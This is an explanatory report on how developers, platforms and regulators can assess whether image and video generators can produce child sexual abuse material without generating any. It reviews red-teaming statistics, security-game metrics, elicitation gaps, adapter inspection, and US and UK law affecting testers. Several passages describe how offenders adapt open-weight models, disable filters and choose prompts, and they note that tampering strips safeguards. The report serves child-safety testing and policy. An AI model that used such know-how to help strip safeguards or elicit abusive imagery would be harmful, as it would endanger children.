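# Testing image and video generators for illegal-output capability without producing illegal outputs

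## How generators are normally tested, and why that fails for illegal content

An image or video generator makes pictures or clips from a written description, an existing picture, or both. Some can also make child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning visual depictions of sexually explicit conduct involving a person under 18, though legal definitions vary by country. Developers that release generators, platforms that host them, and the regulators who oversee them want to know in advance whether a given model can do this. For most kinds of harmful output, testers ask the model for it and look at the result. For CSAM, the request is itself a crime in most places. Researchers have therefore turned to indirect evidence, such as tests on lawful subjects, measurements of a model's internal state, and inspection of the small files people use to modify it.

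### How a diffusion generator makes a picture

Diffusion models are the dominant kind of image generator. Examples include Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and DALL-E (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025, *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*). To train one, developers add varying amounts of random noise to a very large collection of captioned images and adjust a neural network until it predicts the added noise well. The trained network can then start from pure noise and remove it a little at a time until a picture remains.

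A text encoder splits the user's description (the prompt) into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns these into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The system then generates a grid of random numbers. The denoising network takes the grid and the encoded prompt as input, estimates which part of the grid is noise, and subtracts some of it. It repeats this step, often a few dozen times, and the prompt guides each one.

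In most systems the grid is a compressed representation of the picture, called a latent. A 512-by-512 colour picture from Stable Diffusion 1.5 contains 786,432 numbers, while its latent contains 16,384. A separate network, the decoder, expands the latent into pixels only at the end, so there is no picture to look at before then.

At every step, the denoising network also computes internal activations, which are large arrays of intermediate numbers. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari et al., 2026) cites earlier work suggesting that these activations organise high-level concepts in a way that stays coherent from step to step. If so, a tester can learn something about a model by recording its activations without running the decoder.

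A video generator denoises many frames together, using layers that link them so that people and objects keep their shape as they move. Some video generators also add sound. Testers have far more to check per attempt than with an image generator, since a violation can appear in just a few frames of an otherwise harmless clip. Many video generators also accept a still photograph as a starting point, so testers have to consider what users might upload as well as what they might type.

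### Base models, adapters and safeguards

A base model is a general-purpose network that a developer trains from scratch. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers adjusted during training. The image models that Suriyakumar and colleagues studied have between 860 million and 12 billion parameters. Few hobbyists could train a base model like these, but many can fine-tune one, which means continuing its training on a small, specialised set of images.

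Of the common ways to fine-tune a model, low-rank adaptation (LoRA) takes the least compute. It leaves each original weight matrix W frozen and learns an addition to it, ΔW = BA, where B and A are thin matrices. If W measures 1,000 by 1,000 and the shared inner dimension (the rank) is 16, B and A together hold 32,000 numbers, compared with a million in W. The resulting file, called an adapter, takes up a few megabytes and has no effect until someone attaches it to the right base model. For *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) collected 63,288 image adapters from one large hosting platform. Nearly half of those whose rank they could read had a rank of exactly 16.

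People mostly use adapters for a particular drawing style, product or character, but offenders use them too. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline that finds and removes CSAM, reports in *Harm without limits* (2026) that its analysts counted 202 abusive models on a single forum in December 2025, some built to reproduce the likeness of known victims.

A developer's options for dealing with this depend on how it releases the model. Users can reach a closed-weight model only through the provider's service, where the provider can add safeguards such as prompt filters, output classifiers, refusals and account monitoring. Anyone can download and alter an open-weight model. Its developer may include a filter, but as Ó Ciardha and colleagues note, users can switch such filters off, and nobody centrally controls what the model does after it is downloaded.

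### The scale of the problem

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, to which US companies must report suspected CSAM that they become aware of. On the page NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, the centre counts 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. News coverage often gets the last number wrong. Zewe, in *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, an MIT News article, calls all 1.5 million "reports of AI-generated CSAM". NCMEC's own breakdown is quite different (the figures are rounded, and most are minimums):

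| What the 2025 reports concerned | Reports |
|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services: possible CSAM in training data | 1,100,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file with AI, no text prompt included | 145,000 |
| Some AI connection, use unclear | 133,000 |
| Attempts to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and text prompts | 30,000 |
| Other companies: CSAM in training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000 |
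| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000 |

Amazon's 1.1 million reports concern what its scanners found in data gathered for training, so they are not evidence of what generators produce. A company spokesperson quoted in The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026) said that Amazon had set an over-inclusive threshold, which produced many false positives. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) describes the roughly 380,000 reports from early 2025 as matches against a database of known abuse images, none of them AI-generated. These accounts are hard to reconcile, because matches to known material should not yield many false positives.

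Excluding Amazon's reports, NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts more than 182,000 reports of offenders possessing, generating or attempting to generate AI CSAM. That matches the sum of three rows in the table, and most of it comes from the 145,000 cases of people using AI on an existing abuse file. Even without Amazon's reports, the rise since 2023 is steep. IBTimes UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (2026) cites a figure from the research institute Childlight of over 400,000 AI-linked reports for 2025, which is about the total without Amazon's. Childlight cautions that changes in detection and reporting may explain part of the growth.

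Counts of files are more reliable than counts of reports. NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between January 2023 and December 2025, while the companies that submitted material flagged just over 11,000.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) counts only what its analysts have judged criminal under UK law, so its numbers are smaller and cleaner. It assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in 2025, including 3,443 videos, up from 13 the year before. In October 2026 the IWF (2026) announced that it had found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of the year than in all of 2025. Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) gives the half-year figure as 6,310, for still images only, up from just over 4,500. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* acknowledges that these totals depend partly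 on where analysts look, and suggests that the spread of open video models in 2025 may have contributed to the jump in videos.

### The ordinary test

Developers normally look for harmful abilities by red teaming, which means acting as a user who wants to misuse the system. Testers decide which harms matter, write prompts that might elicit them, run the prompts, judge the outputs against written criteria and count the failures. Engineers then change the model or its safeguards, and the testers try again. *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), a guide from the Technology Coalition, the technology industry's child-protection alliance, distinguishes manual from automated testing. In manual testing, experts improvise and sometimes find an entirely new way to make the system fail. In automated testing, software writes and scores prompts in bulk, which covers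 more cases and produces usable statistics but may miss attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

A failure count means little on its own. Five hundred harmful outputs in 1,000 attempts is a rate of 50 per cent; in ten million attempts it is 0.005 per cent. A count may also rise because the testers have improved. The Technology Coalition has an interest in this point, since its members want to avoid headlines about their failure counts, but the point is correct. It applies equally to low counts, since a test that found nothing may have been weak.

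All of this assumes that somebody can make the harmful output and look at it.

### Where the method breaks down

The law is the hardest barrier. In *Position: Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) compare what mainly US rules allow the general public, AI developers and providers, reporting hotlines, and law enforcement to do. Only law enforcement may generate CSAM to test whether a model can produce it, but police forces might lack the money or technical staff. Hotlines may hold the material and help others build detectors, but they may not run this test. Suriyakumar and colleagues add that in several jurisdictions, including the United States, attempting to generate CSAM is illegal regardless of the purpose or whether the attempt succeeds. Testers who try to avoid generating CSAM can still do so by accident, so the Technology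 Coalition has written a standard template for companies to report CSAM that surfaces during red teaming.

Other sexual content raises related problems. Non-consensual intimate images depict real people. CBS News' *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025* (2026) cites an estimate that xAI's chatbot Grok was producing about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute in December 2025. Extreme pornography is illegal even to possess in the UK. But a tester can usually examine a model's adult sexual output lawfully by using invented or consenting adults. Kale and colleagues describe CSAM as the only medium that US law forbids anyone to create, possess or distribute. Because the ban on producing it is the strictest, CSAM is the main case for testing methods that generate no output.

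Even with a legal exemption, someone would still have to look at the results. Kale and colleagues cite research on content moderators, police officers and data labellers that documents lasting psychological harm from such exposure, including trauma and post-traumatic stress. They list the effect of AI-generated CSAM on red teamers as an open question, so the evidence comes from related jobs, but testers probably wouldn't fare much better. Blurring tools and automated scoring reduce what people have to see, but image generators are especially prone to fail on strange, unforeseen prompts, which human testers are good at finding.

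Hosting platforms have too many models to test this way, even where the content is legal. Suriyakumar and colleagues cite one platform's report of hundreds of thousands of new adapters trained in a single month. Not all trained adapters are published, and Zewe gives a lower figure of thousands of model variations appearing online each month. Even with 5,000 adapters a month, running 200 test prompts on each would produce a million images to review. Many of those prompts would fail to activate the adapter, because it may respond only to a particular word its maker chose.

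Platforms also can't rely on what uploaders write about their files. In the survey by Africa and colleagues, 21 per cent of adapters carried a detailed record of their training. Another 45 per cent recorded little more than the base model, the length of training and one trigger word. Uploaders with something to hide also have good reason to make these descriptions misleading.

### What the restrictions do to research

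Kale and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and the child-safety nonprofit Thorn, focus mainly on the research behind companies' tests. They argue that AI safety techniques generally assume a researcher can obtain the harmful data and provoke the harmful behaviour, and that neither assumption holds for CSAM. They list 15 open problems, from cleaning training data to maintaining released models, and mark ten as subject to restrictions on evaluation.

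Developers can scan a training set and remove the CSAM they detect, but no scanner is perfect. Testing directly whether removing 99.9 per cent of it keeps a model from learning to produce more would mean training models on sets cleaned to different degrees and then prompting each one for the illegal output, which nobody outside law enforcement may do. Defences against harmful fine-tuning face a similar problem, because they often need to train the model on the task they are meant to block. Other tools add invisible changes to a photograph so that editing software fails on it, but to confirm that such a tool protects pictures of children, a researcher would have to attempt the abusive edit. The few organisations that may lawfully hold CSAM can build classifiers from it, but they have no public benchmark for comparing those classifiers.

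The paper responds to the objection that child safety needs only more diligent use of existing techniques by pointing out that legal and ethical limits rule some of them out. A stronger objection is that the law is the obstacle, so legislators should change it. Kale and colleagues partly agree, and ask policymakers to create secure routes for vetted institutions to evaluate models for this capability. This would help those institutions, but it would do little for a platform facing thousands of uploads or a university group without vetted status, and reviewers would still need protection. There would therefore still be a case for output-free methods if the law changed, though a weaker one.

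The paper is limited as evidence. It is a position paper with two small demonstrations, written from a US perspective, and it does not measure how much research the restrictions have prevented. It also says that auditing for CSAM capability through interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, is unexplored, but such work had begun before the paper appeared in July 2026. In April 2026, Suriyakumar and colleagues, a team that includes Portnoff and two of the paper's other authors, reported a method of reading internal activations, which they had tried on real CSAM adapters accessed through authorised organisations.

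## What it means to say a model can or cannot produce something

People often conflate four claims when they say a generator "cannot" make CSAM. The weakest is that everyday requests do not produce it. The second is that the service, meaning the model together with its safeguards, blocks people who ask for it on purpose. The third is that no prompt produces it from the model even with every safeguard removed. The strongest is that nobody with few resources can alter the model to produce it, for instance by attaching an adapter.

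Each claim can be true while the stronger ones are false. A model may be able to produce prohibited content but never do so for users who want landscapes. A prompt filter may block every request for CSAM even though the model behind it would have complied. A bare model may fail on every prompt but succeed after an hour of extra training. The stronger claims do imply the weaker ones, so if a model can't produce the content even after being altered, the original can't either, because making no change counts as one of the possible alterations.

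The claim that matters most depends on how the developer releases the model. Users of an open-weight model can switch off its filters, so a claim about what the service can produce offers almost no protection, and the claim about what the model can produce after alteration matters most. For a closed-weight model, the claim about the service matters most, at least while the weights stay secret.

Company statements can be hard to place on this scale. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), a post about safeguards against CSAM and intimate imagery among other risks, reports that the company's FLUX.2 image models showed more than ten times fewer vulnerabilities in third-party evaluations. This claim describes relative resistance, so it would fit a drop from 50 per cent to under 5 per cent or from one in 1,000 to under one in 10,000. Neither drop would mean that the models cannot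 produce the material.

### One success against many failures

One verified image settles that a model can produce something. Failed attempts never settle that it can't, because the next prompt might work.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) measures the strength of a test result with a likelihood ratio: how much more probable the result is if the model has the capability than if it lacks it. If a tester reproduces a harmful output with a procedure that raises a false alarm one time in 100, the ratio is 100, which is strong evidence of capability. A run of failures leaves the ratio near 1, because a model that succeeds only rarely would probably have failed every time too. Kaur writes that this holds however long the run is, but that is true only if capable models have no known minimum success rate. If they all succeeded at least 1% of the time, 1,000 straight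 failures would be very good evidence of inability, but nobody knows of any such minimum.

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about language models. The worst behaviour testers find by trying inputs is only a lower bound on the worst the model would do, because no one can try every input. There are more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe.

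A single prohibited image would prove that a model can produce CSAM, but testers may not make one. Where the law punishes attempts, they cannot lawfully collect a series of failures either. Sampling statistics still matter because tests with lawful stand-ins depend on them, and so would any direct test by an authorised body.

### The security game

Cryptographers often measure the security of a system by an attacker's chance of winning a precisely defined game. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, carry this idea over to image generators. The adversary is a user who wants a certain kind of image from a model M. One round has four steps:

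1. The adversary applies an adaptation algorithm T to the model, which gives a new model M′ = T(M). Doing nothing counts as an adaptation.
2. The adversary draws a prompt p and a starting grid of noise z from probability distributions that the adversary has chosen.
3. The adapted model generates an image, x = M′(p, z).
4. A labelling function L assigns labels to the image. The adversary wins if they match the labels the adversary wanted.

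The adversary can freely choose the adaptation, the prompts and the noise if the weights are open, but usually only the prompts if they are closed, although some providers sell fine-tuning of closed models. In the simplest version of the game, the label is either "CSAM" or "not CSAM". Creţu and colleagues allow further labels, such as whether an image looks like a photograph or resembles a particular child, because an offender may care about those too.

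Let r be the chance of winning with one image. If attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − r)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − r)^n. The query count, Q, is the smallest n that brings this chance up to a chosen level, which Creţu and colleagues set at 95 per cent. If one image in four succeeds, Q is 11. If one in 100 does, Q is 299. (In their own experiment, with a child wearing glasses as the lawful stand-in, Q never rose above 12 even for models trained on data with most images of children removed.)

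Ideally, a model would count as secure only if no adversary could win. Creţu and colleagues explain that nobody can establish this, by proof or by testing. A proof would require a much better theory than anyone has of what text-to-image models can do. An exhaustive test would have to run every prompt with every possible grid of noise, and repeat this for every adaptation.

They fall back on a weaker condition, which applies to one specified adversary at a time:

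t₁ + t₂ × Q ≥ t_max

Here t₁ is the time needed to adapt the model, t₂ is the time needed to generate and label one image, and t_max is a period long enough for the developer to consider the model secure. The paper's example for t_max is 20 years.

That standard is demanding. If the adversary leaves the model unchanged and spends ten seconds on each image, Q would have to reach roughly 63 million, since twenty years is about 631 million seconds. That corresponds to a success rate of about one in 21 million. An adversary with 100 machines could make the same number of attempts in about ten weeks.

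For open-weight models, t₁ is the weak term because existing adaptation methods take under an hour on hardware that anyone can rent cheaply. Creţu and colleagues say defences should aim to make successful adaptation about as laborious as training a model from scratch. For closed-weight models, the aim is to make Q very large.

Q depends on both the model and the adversary, so no model has a single Q. A low value is enough to show that a defence is inadequate, as Creţu and colleagues point out, but a high value is much harder to interpret. Offenders are highly motivated, can share computing costs, and may not mind waiting days for a result. There is also no good way to measure how much of the range of possible strategies a test has covered.

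Labelling the images is also difficult. Raters in their study sometimes disagreed about whether an image showed a child, and "sexual conduct" is ambiguous too. Creţu and colleagues therefore argue that defences should aim to stop a model from producing images that offenders would find useful, rather than every image that might count as CSAM. This makes sense for an engineer choosing between defences, but it is less helpful to a regulator because the US definition has no exception for images that offenders would reject as too crude.

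### What a clean test rules out

If a tester makes 1,000 independent attempts and gets no hits, the true success rate, r, could be zero, or it could be higher and the tester was lucky. Setting the chance of getting no hits at 5 per cent and solving (1 − r)^1000 = 0.05 gives r ≈ 0.3 per cent, which statisticians call the 95 per cent upper bound. At any higher rate, fewer than one in 20 such 1,000-attempt tests would produce no hits. Dividing three by the number of attempts approximates this bound. Kaur, who traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, gives the exact bound for 520 prompts with no hits as 0.57 per cent, or one in 174.

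An offender who draws from the same prompts, using a model exactly at the 0.3 per cent bound, has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding within about 1,000 attempts. This matches the number of test attempts because both calculations solve the same equation. A clean run of n attempts therefore supports, with 95 per cent confidence, only the claim that Q is at least n. To certify the 63 million in the 20-year example, a tester would need about 63 million clean attempts, and would use as much machine time as the offender.

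The formula also gives the chance that a test of 1,000 attempts finds nothing in a model that does have the capability:

| True success rate per attempt | Chance that 1,000 attempts all fail | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | under 0.01% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 299,572 |

Kaur mainly defends clean tests, which some critics have dismissed as nearly worthless. When a harm is common, its absence from a few hundred attempts is informative, as the first row of the table shows, so a clean test can somewhat reassure a developer who wants to know whether a model fails often. But for CSAM, a rate of one in 10,000 would still be intolerable on a service that handles millions of requests, and nine in ten tests of this size would miss it.

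These figures are also valid only if the attempts are independent, which they rarely are. Testers tend to write prompts from a limited set of templates, and prompts from one template tend to succeed or fail together. A standard correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 attempts are equivalent to about 526 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.3 to roughly 0.57 per cent. Kaur cautions that this is an approximation, but any positive correlation raises the upper bound.

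### Why a real adversary breaks the assumption

More importantly, the bound applies only to someone who draws prompts from the same pool as the tester, and offenders choose their prompts deliberately.

If 999 prompts in a pool of 1,000 never work and one works half the time, the average success rate is 0.05 per cent. A test of 1,000 random draws from this pool would produce no successes about 61 per cent of the time. A person drawing at random would need about 6,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of success, while a person who knows the working prompt would need five. Creţu and colleagues expect offenders to collude, in which case only one of them has to find the prompt.

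Kaur makes the general point that finding no failures on one distribution of prompts places no upper limit on the failure rate under another, unless something links the two. All the failures could come from the kind of prompt an offender would almost always use, which the tester may have hardly sampled.

Offenders also learn from each attempt, and a good red team does the same, which makes its results harder to count. Kaur counts 100 prompts from an expert, each shaped by the response to the last, as one trial. The value of that trial depends on how well the whole campaign separates capable models from incapable ones. If the campaign would succeed against 90 per cent of models with an unacceptable risk and 10 per cent of acceptable ones, a single failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. If it would succeed equally often against both kinds, its failure is no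 evidence of safety or risk, however often it has succeeded before.

To estimate the first of those percentages, testers need a positive control, a model they already know has the capability. Developers can build one for many kinds of harm. For CSAM, though, running the control would mean repeatedly producing the material. Without a control, it is hard to judge how much a failed campaign against the real target proves, even if the testers were very skilled.

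Researchers have developed ways to learn more from a small test, mostly with language models. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how likely each query is to produce the bad output, even when the one answer a tester would normally see is harmless. A few queries with the highest probabilities often account for most of the risk. Those top values grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases, so Jones and colleagues fit a line through the ten highest (after a logarithmic transformation) and extend it. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They assume, however, that users do not adapt and that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. The method corrects for the small size of a test but not for the choice of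 prompts.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several safety-trained models, repeating each request word for word. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6 per cent of the requests when sampled once per request, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent when sampled 10,000 times per request. Because sampling on that scale takes a lot of compute, Angell and colleagues also built a deliberately unsafe version of each model, sampled from that, and weighted each output by how much less (or more) likely the original model was to produce it. This let them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from just 500 samples. They also found that rewording a query, with no adversarial intent, could change its probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, which should worry anyone who relies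 on a fixed list of test prompts.

Neither method is easy to apply to CSAM. Angell and colleagues save effort by making harmful outputs more frequent, which is the opposite of what a CSAM tester needs. Jones and colleagues can often skip sampling because a language model assigns a probability to any text they give it, but doing the same with an image generator would require a prohibited image to score. Testers could still try both ideas on lawful stand-ins.

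### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test brings out of a model and what somebody could bring out of it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, treats any capability claim that omits how the testers elicited the capability as a claim about a testing configuration. It cites work by the evaluation organisation METR in which, on certain tasks, changing the elicitation made much more difference than changing the model version. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of elicitation techniques, notes that people have repeatedly found latent capabilities in language models, sometimes long after release.

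Experiments with harmless shapes have shown the same gap in image generators. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small diffusion models on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. For part of training, the models failed when prompted plainly but produced small blue circles when the researchers intervened on their internal representations. The paper borrows a distinction from cognitive science between competence (having an ability) and performance (using it in a given situation), and a prompt test measures performance.

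Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025), in *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, found the gap in fully trained models as well. Their pictures showed two coloured shapes, one partly hidden behind the other. Models trained without any pictures of a square in front could not produce a red triangle behind a green square when prompted. Adding a learned list of numbers to the encoded prompt, a technique called steering, produced the right picture more than half the time without any change to the weights.

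However, the researchers had to fit those numbers using pictures of the combination they wanted the model to produce. The experiment therefore falls between prompting a bare model and altering it, and it suggests that the line between what a model can do when prompted and what it can do when altered is less sharp than it looks. A failed prompt is poor evidence that a model lacks an ability, but models can lack abilities, and prompting did not explain every failure in the experiment. Once a concept appeared in fewer than about 1 per cent of the training pictures, success fell sharply with prompting and, to a lesser extent, with steering. No method did well when the training captions left out most of the relevant details.

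The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* recommends testing models at the upper limit of their abilities, to avoid underestimating them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says testers should try as hard as a motivated bad actor would, including by fine-tuning, and should use models without safeguards that suppress their abilities. It also notes that a model's performance can always be improved further, so testers have no clear point at which to stop.

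For an open-weight generator, a motivated bad actor's effort includes altering the model. *TamperBench* (2026) reports that all 21 language models it covers lost their safeguards to at least one form of tampering. Altered models can also help testers assess unaltered ones. Che and colleagues found that success rates against altered language models could be used to estimate how well new prompt-based attacks would do, and that the estimates were usually too high rather than too low. A tester who can't foresee every prompt can at least use this as a margin of safety, provided the alteration and its outputs are lawful.

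## What the law allows testers to do

The law on altering a model and collecting its outputs varies by country and treats each step of a test separately. In a direct test for CSAM, someone prompts the model, the model generates an image, a disk stores the file, and a reviewer opens it. The tester may also need a model adapted for the purpose. In the United States and Britain, nearly all of these acts can be crimes.

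### Which steps can be offences

| Step in a test | US federal law | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a prompt that fails | Attempted production | Attempted making |
| Generating an image | Production | Making an indecent "pseudo-photograph" |
| Keeping the file | Possession | Possession |
| Opening the file | Accessing with intent to view (some images only) | Usually a further act of making |
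| Sending it to a colleague | Distribution | Distributing or showing |
| Holding a model adapted for the purpose | No dedicated offence in the main statutes | New offence, not in force in late August 2026 |

Intent matters at every step, but a protective motive is little defence for the person who generates the image. The US offences require a person to act knowingly, and a tester who asks for CSAM to see whether the model complies knows what the output would be. In *R v Smith and Jayson* (2002), the English Court of Appeal held that making an image requires a deliberate act by someone who knows that the image is, or is likely to be, indecent. English law accepts a "legitimate reason" for possessing or showing an image, but not for making one. The exception for making is narrower, and the defendant must prove that making the image was necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or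 for criminal proceedings. A company's red team could try to rely on that exception, but would take some legal risk.

Someone who tests harmless prompts and unexpectedly gets an illegal image has not knowingly produced it, though keeping the file after noticing would be knowing possession. The law is less clear when a tester runs a batch expecting a few prompts in every thousand to produce illegal images. At a low expected rate, no particular image would probably count as "likely" to be illegal, but this argument weakens as the rate rises.

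An attempt requires an intention to commit the offence and a real step towards committing it, and typing the prompt is plausibly such a step. In England, under the Criminal Attempts Act 1981, a person can be guilty of an attempt even if the offence was impossible. A tester who directly prompts a model for illegal output can therefore commit a crime even if the model was never capable of producing it.

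US law makes a small allowance for brief possession. A person who holds fewer than three images has a defence if they promptly destroy them or report them to law enforcement, and let nobody else see them. This helps people who stumble on CSAM, but it is a defence to possession and not to production. (Whether software that deletes each output instantly avoids liability is a separate question.)

Stopping before the decoder turns the latent into pixels may not avoid liability either. The US definition of a visual depiction includes stored data "capable of conversion into a visual image", and Britain's Protection of Children Act 1978 has a similar clause. A finished latent seems to fit, since decoding it is one routine operation. Methods that never request the content or complete a latent are legally much safer.

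### United States: images of no real child

Section 2252A of title 18 of the US Code, one of the two main provisions that apply, covers child pornography, the statutory term for CSAM. The definition includes computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from images of a real minor and images altered to show an identifiable child. Except in cases about an identifiable child, a defendant can generally defend against the charge by proving that nobody used an actual minor to produce the image.

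Section 1466A closes much of that gap. It punishes producing, distributing, receiving or possessing obscene depictions of minors in sexually explicit conduct, as well as attempts, and prosecutors need not show that the minor exists. An image is obscene if it appeals to a prurient interest, is patently offensive and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. A tester might argue that an output has scientific value because it came from an experiment, but the value must be in the work itself, and few companies would want to be the first to make that argument.

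OpenAI has stated that red teaming with even simulated CSAM is illegal. This is nearly correct for generating such images, but the law on possessing them is less uniform, as a recent case shows.

In October 2023, Meta reported an Instagram user who had apparently sent AI-generated abuse images to a minor. Prosecutors allege that Steven Anderegg made hundreds of such images at home with Stable Diffusion. They charged him under section 1466A with producing, distributing and possessing obscene depictions of minors, and with transferring them to a child under 16. The trial judge dismissed the possession charge, and the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal on 25 August 2026.

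In *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, Judge Lee (2026), writing for the court, relied on two Supreme Court precedents. *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) protects the possession of obscene material at home. The Supreme Court later allowed states to punish home possession of images of actual children, but in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) it rejected essentially the same justifications for banning virtual images. The government conceded that the images in Anderegg's case depict no actual child. Lee voiced concern about the limits these precedents set but held that an appeals court cannot change them.

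*Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) renewed discussion of the ruling in Britain in November, though it misdates the ruling to October. The ruling qualifies the claim by Kale and colleagues that US law forbids anyone to possess CSAM, but it changes very little for testers. The production charge against Anderegg stands, and testers need to generate images or video. The protection also applies only to a person at home, so it doesn't help a company with an office and rented servers.

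Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, also says in El Espectador's *Corte de EE. UU. avala guardar en casa imágenes de abuso infantil* that under the ruling the government can still prosecute people who produce such images, download them from someone else or take them out of the house. The newspaper also reports that Lee and a second judge, Joshua Kolar, separately asked the Supreme Court to revisit its 2002 decision.

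If a model was trained on real abuse images, the premise that its outputs involve no real victim may be false. The judges in Anderegg's case left this issue open because they did not have the evidence to decide it. A tester examining somebody else's model will often have no better information about its training data.

### Proposals to protect testers in the United States

No federal law protects companies or researchers who test whether a model can make CSAM, according to *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025). Some states do offer protection, such as Arkansas, whose law on possessing CSAM includes an exception for adversarial testing. But a state exception gives no protection against a federal charge, so a company would gain little by moving its testing to one of these states.

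Pfefferkorn, who co-wrote a 2025 Stanford report on AI-generated CSAM, wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour, meaning a law that shields testers who meet set conditions. She also described weaker options to Mithani. The Department of Justice could publish a letter promising not to prosecute good-faith testing, similar to its 2022 policy of not charging good-faith security researchers under the federal computer-crime statute. A president could issue an executive order. A later administration could withdraw either, so a company might hesitate to build a permanent testing programme that relies on one. Companies could also negotiate private agreements with the department, but Pfefferkorn points out that this doesn't scale.

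Legal uncertainty already affects the people who build detection tools. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, told Mithani that his team would do more red teaming if it knew which parts were legally risky. When one of Thorn's own models underperforms, the engineers have to wait for feedback from partners that are allowed to store and review CSAM. This is slower than ordinary software development, where an engineer can test a change the same day.

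Two bills in the current Congress address related activities, but neither would cover a red team that prompts a generator and keeps the result. Senator Cornyn's PROACTIV AI Data Act would limit the liability of developers that screen their training data for CSAM. It had been before the Senate Commerce Committee since July 2025 and was still there in May 2026, according to the bill tracker LegiList. The Safe Cloud Storage Act would protect approved cloud companies that store abuse material for law enforcement. It went from the Senate to the House on 21 May 2026, according to BillTrack50.

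Part of the obstacle is political. Pfefferkorn described a feeling in Congress that large technology companies deserve punishment and that making red teaming safer would help them. She suggested a short, single-purpose bill modeled on the REPORT Act of 2024, which passed the Senate by unanimous consent. That act lengthened the time companies must preserve the material they report to NCMEC.

### United Kingdom: the offence aimed at models

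In Britain, by contrast, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offence aimed at abusive models and a power to exempt authorised testers. It received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026.

Making, possessing or distributing AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM) was already illegal in the UK, but having a model tuned to produce it was not. Section 72 makes it an offence in England and Wales to make or adapt a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. The maximum sentence is five years. "Thing" includes programs, electronic information and services, so it covers an adapter. Sections 73 and 74 create matching offences for Northern Ireland and Scotland.

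Under the words "made or adapted for use", a general-purpose generator does not become a CSA image-generator just because it can be misused. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet states that the offence will not criminalise AI developers. A researcher who deliberately trains a model to have the capability, as a tester would to build a positive control, is at greater legal risk and could commit the offence before the model generates any images.

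People charged with possession have a defence if they were sent the model without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time, or if they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. Anyone charged has a defence if they can prove that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. The intelligence agencies, the communications regulator Ofcom and people who assist Ofcom in its online safety work have separate defences. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* protects a hosting service that stores a user's file without knowing what it is, as long as the service promptly removes the file or blocks access once it finds out.

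Directors and managers who consent to or connive in a company's offence are also liable. UK nationals and companies can commit the offence abroad, which limits the option of moving a test overseas.

These provisions were not yet in force on 25 August 2026, when the official online text still marked them as "prospective". Commencement regulations could have brought them into force since then.

### United Kingdom: the testing defence

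Section 111 lets the Secretary of State make regulations creating defences for people authorised to carry out "technology testing activities". These activities include investigating whether someone has made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, which would cover examining a suspicious adapter. They also include testing whether a technology may be used for that purpose, which would cover checking an ordinary generator before release. The definition extends to acts done "in connection with" testing, so it could plausibly cover storage and review as well as prompting.

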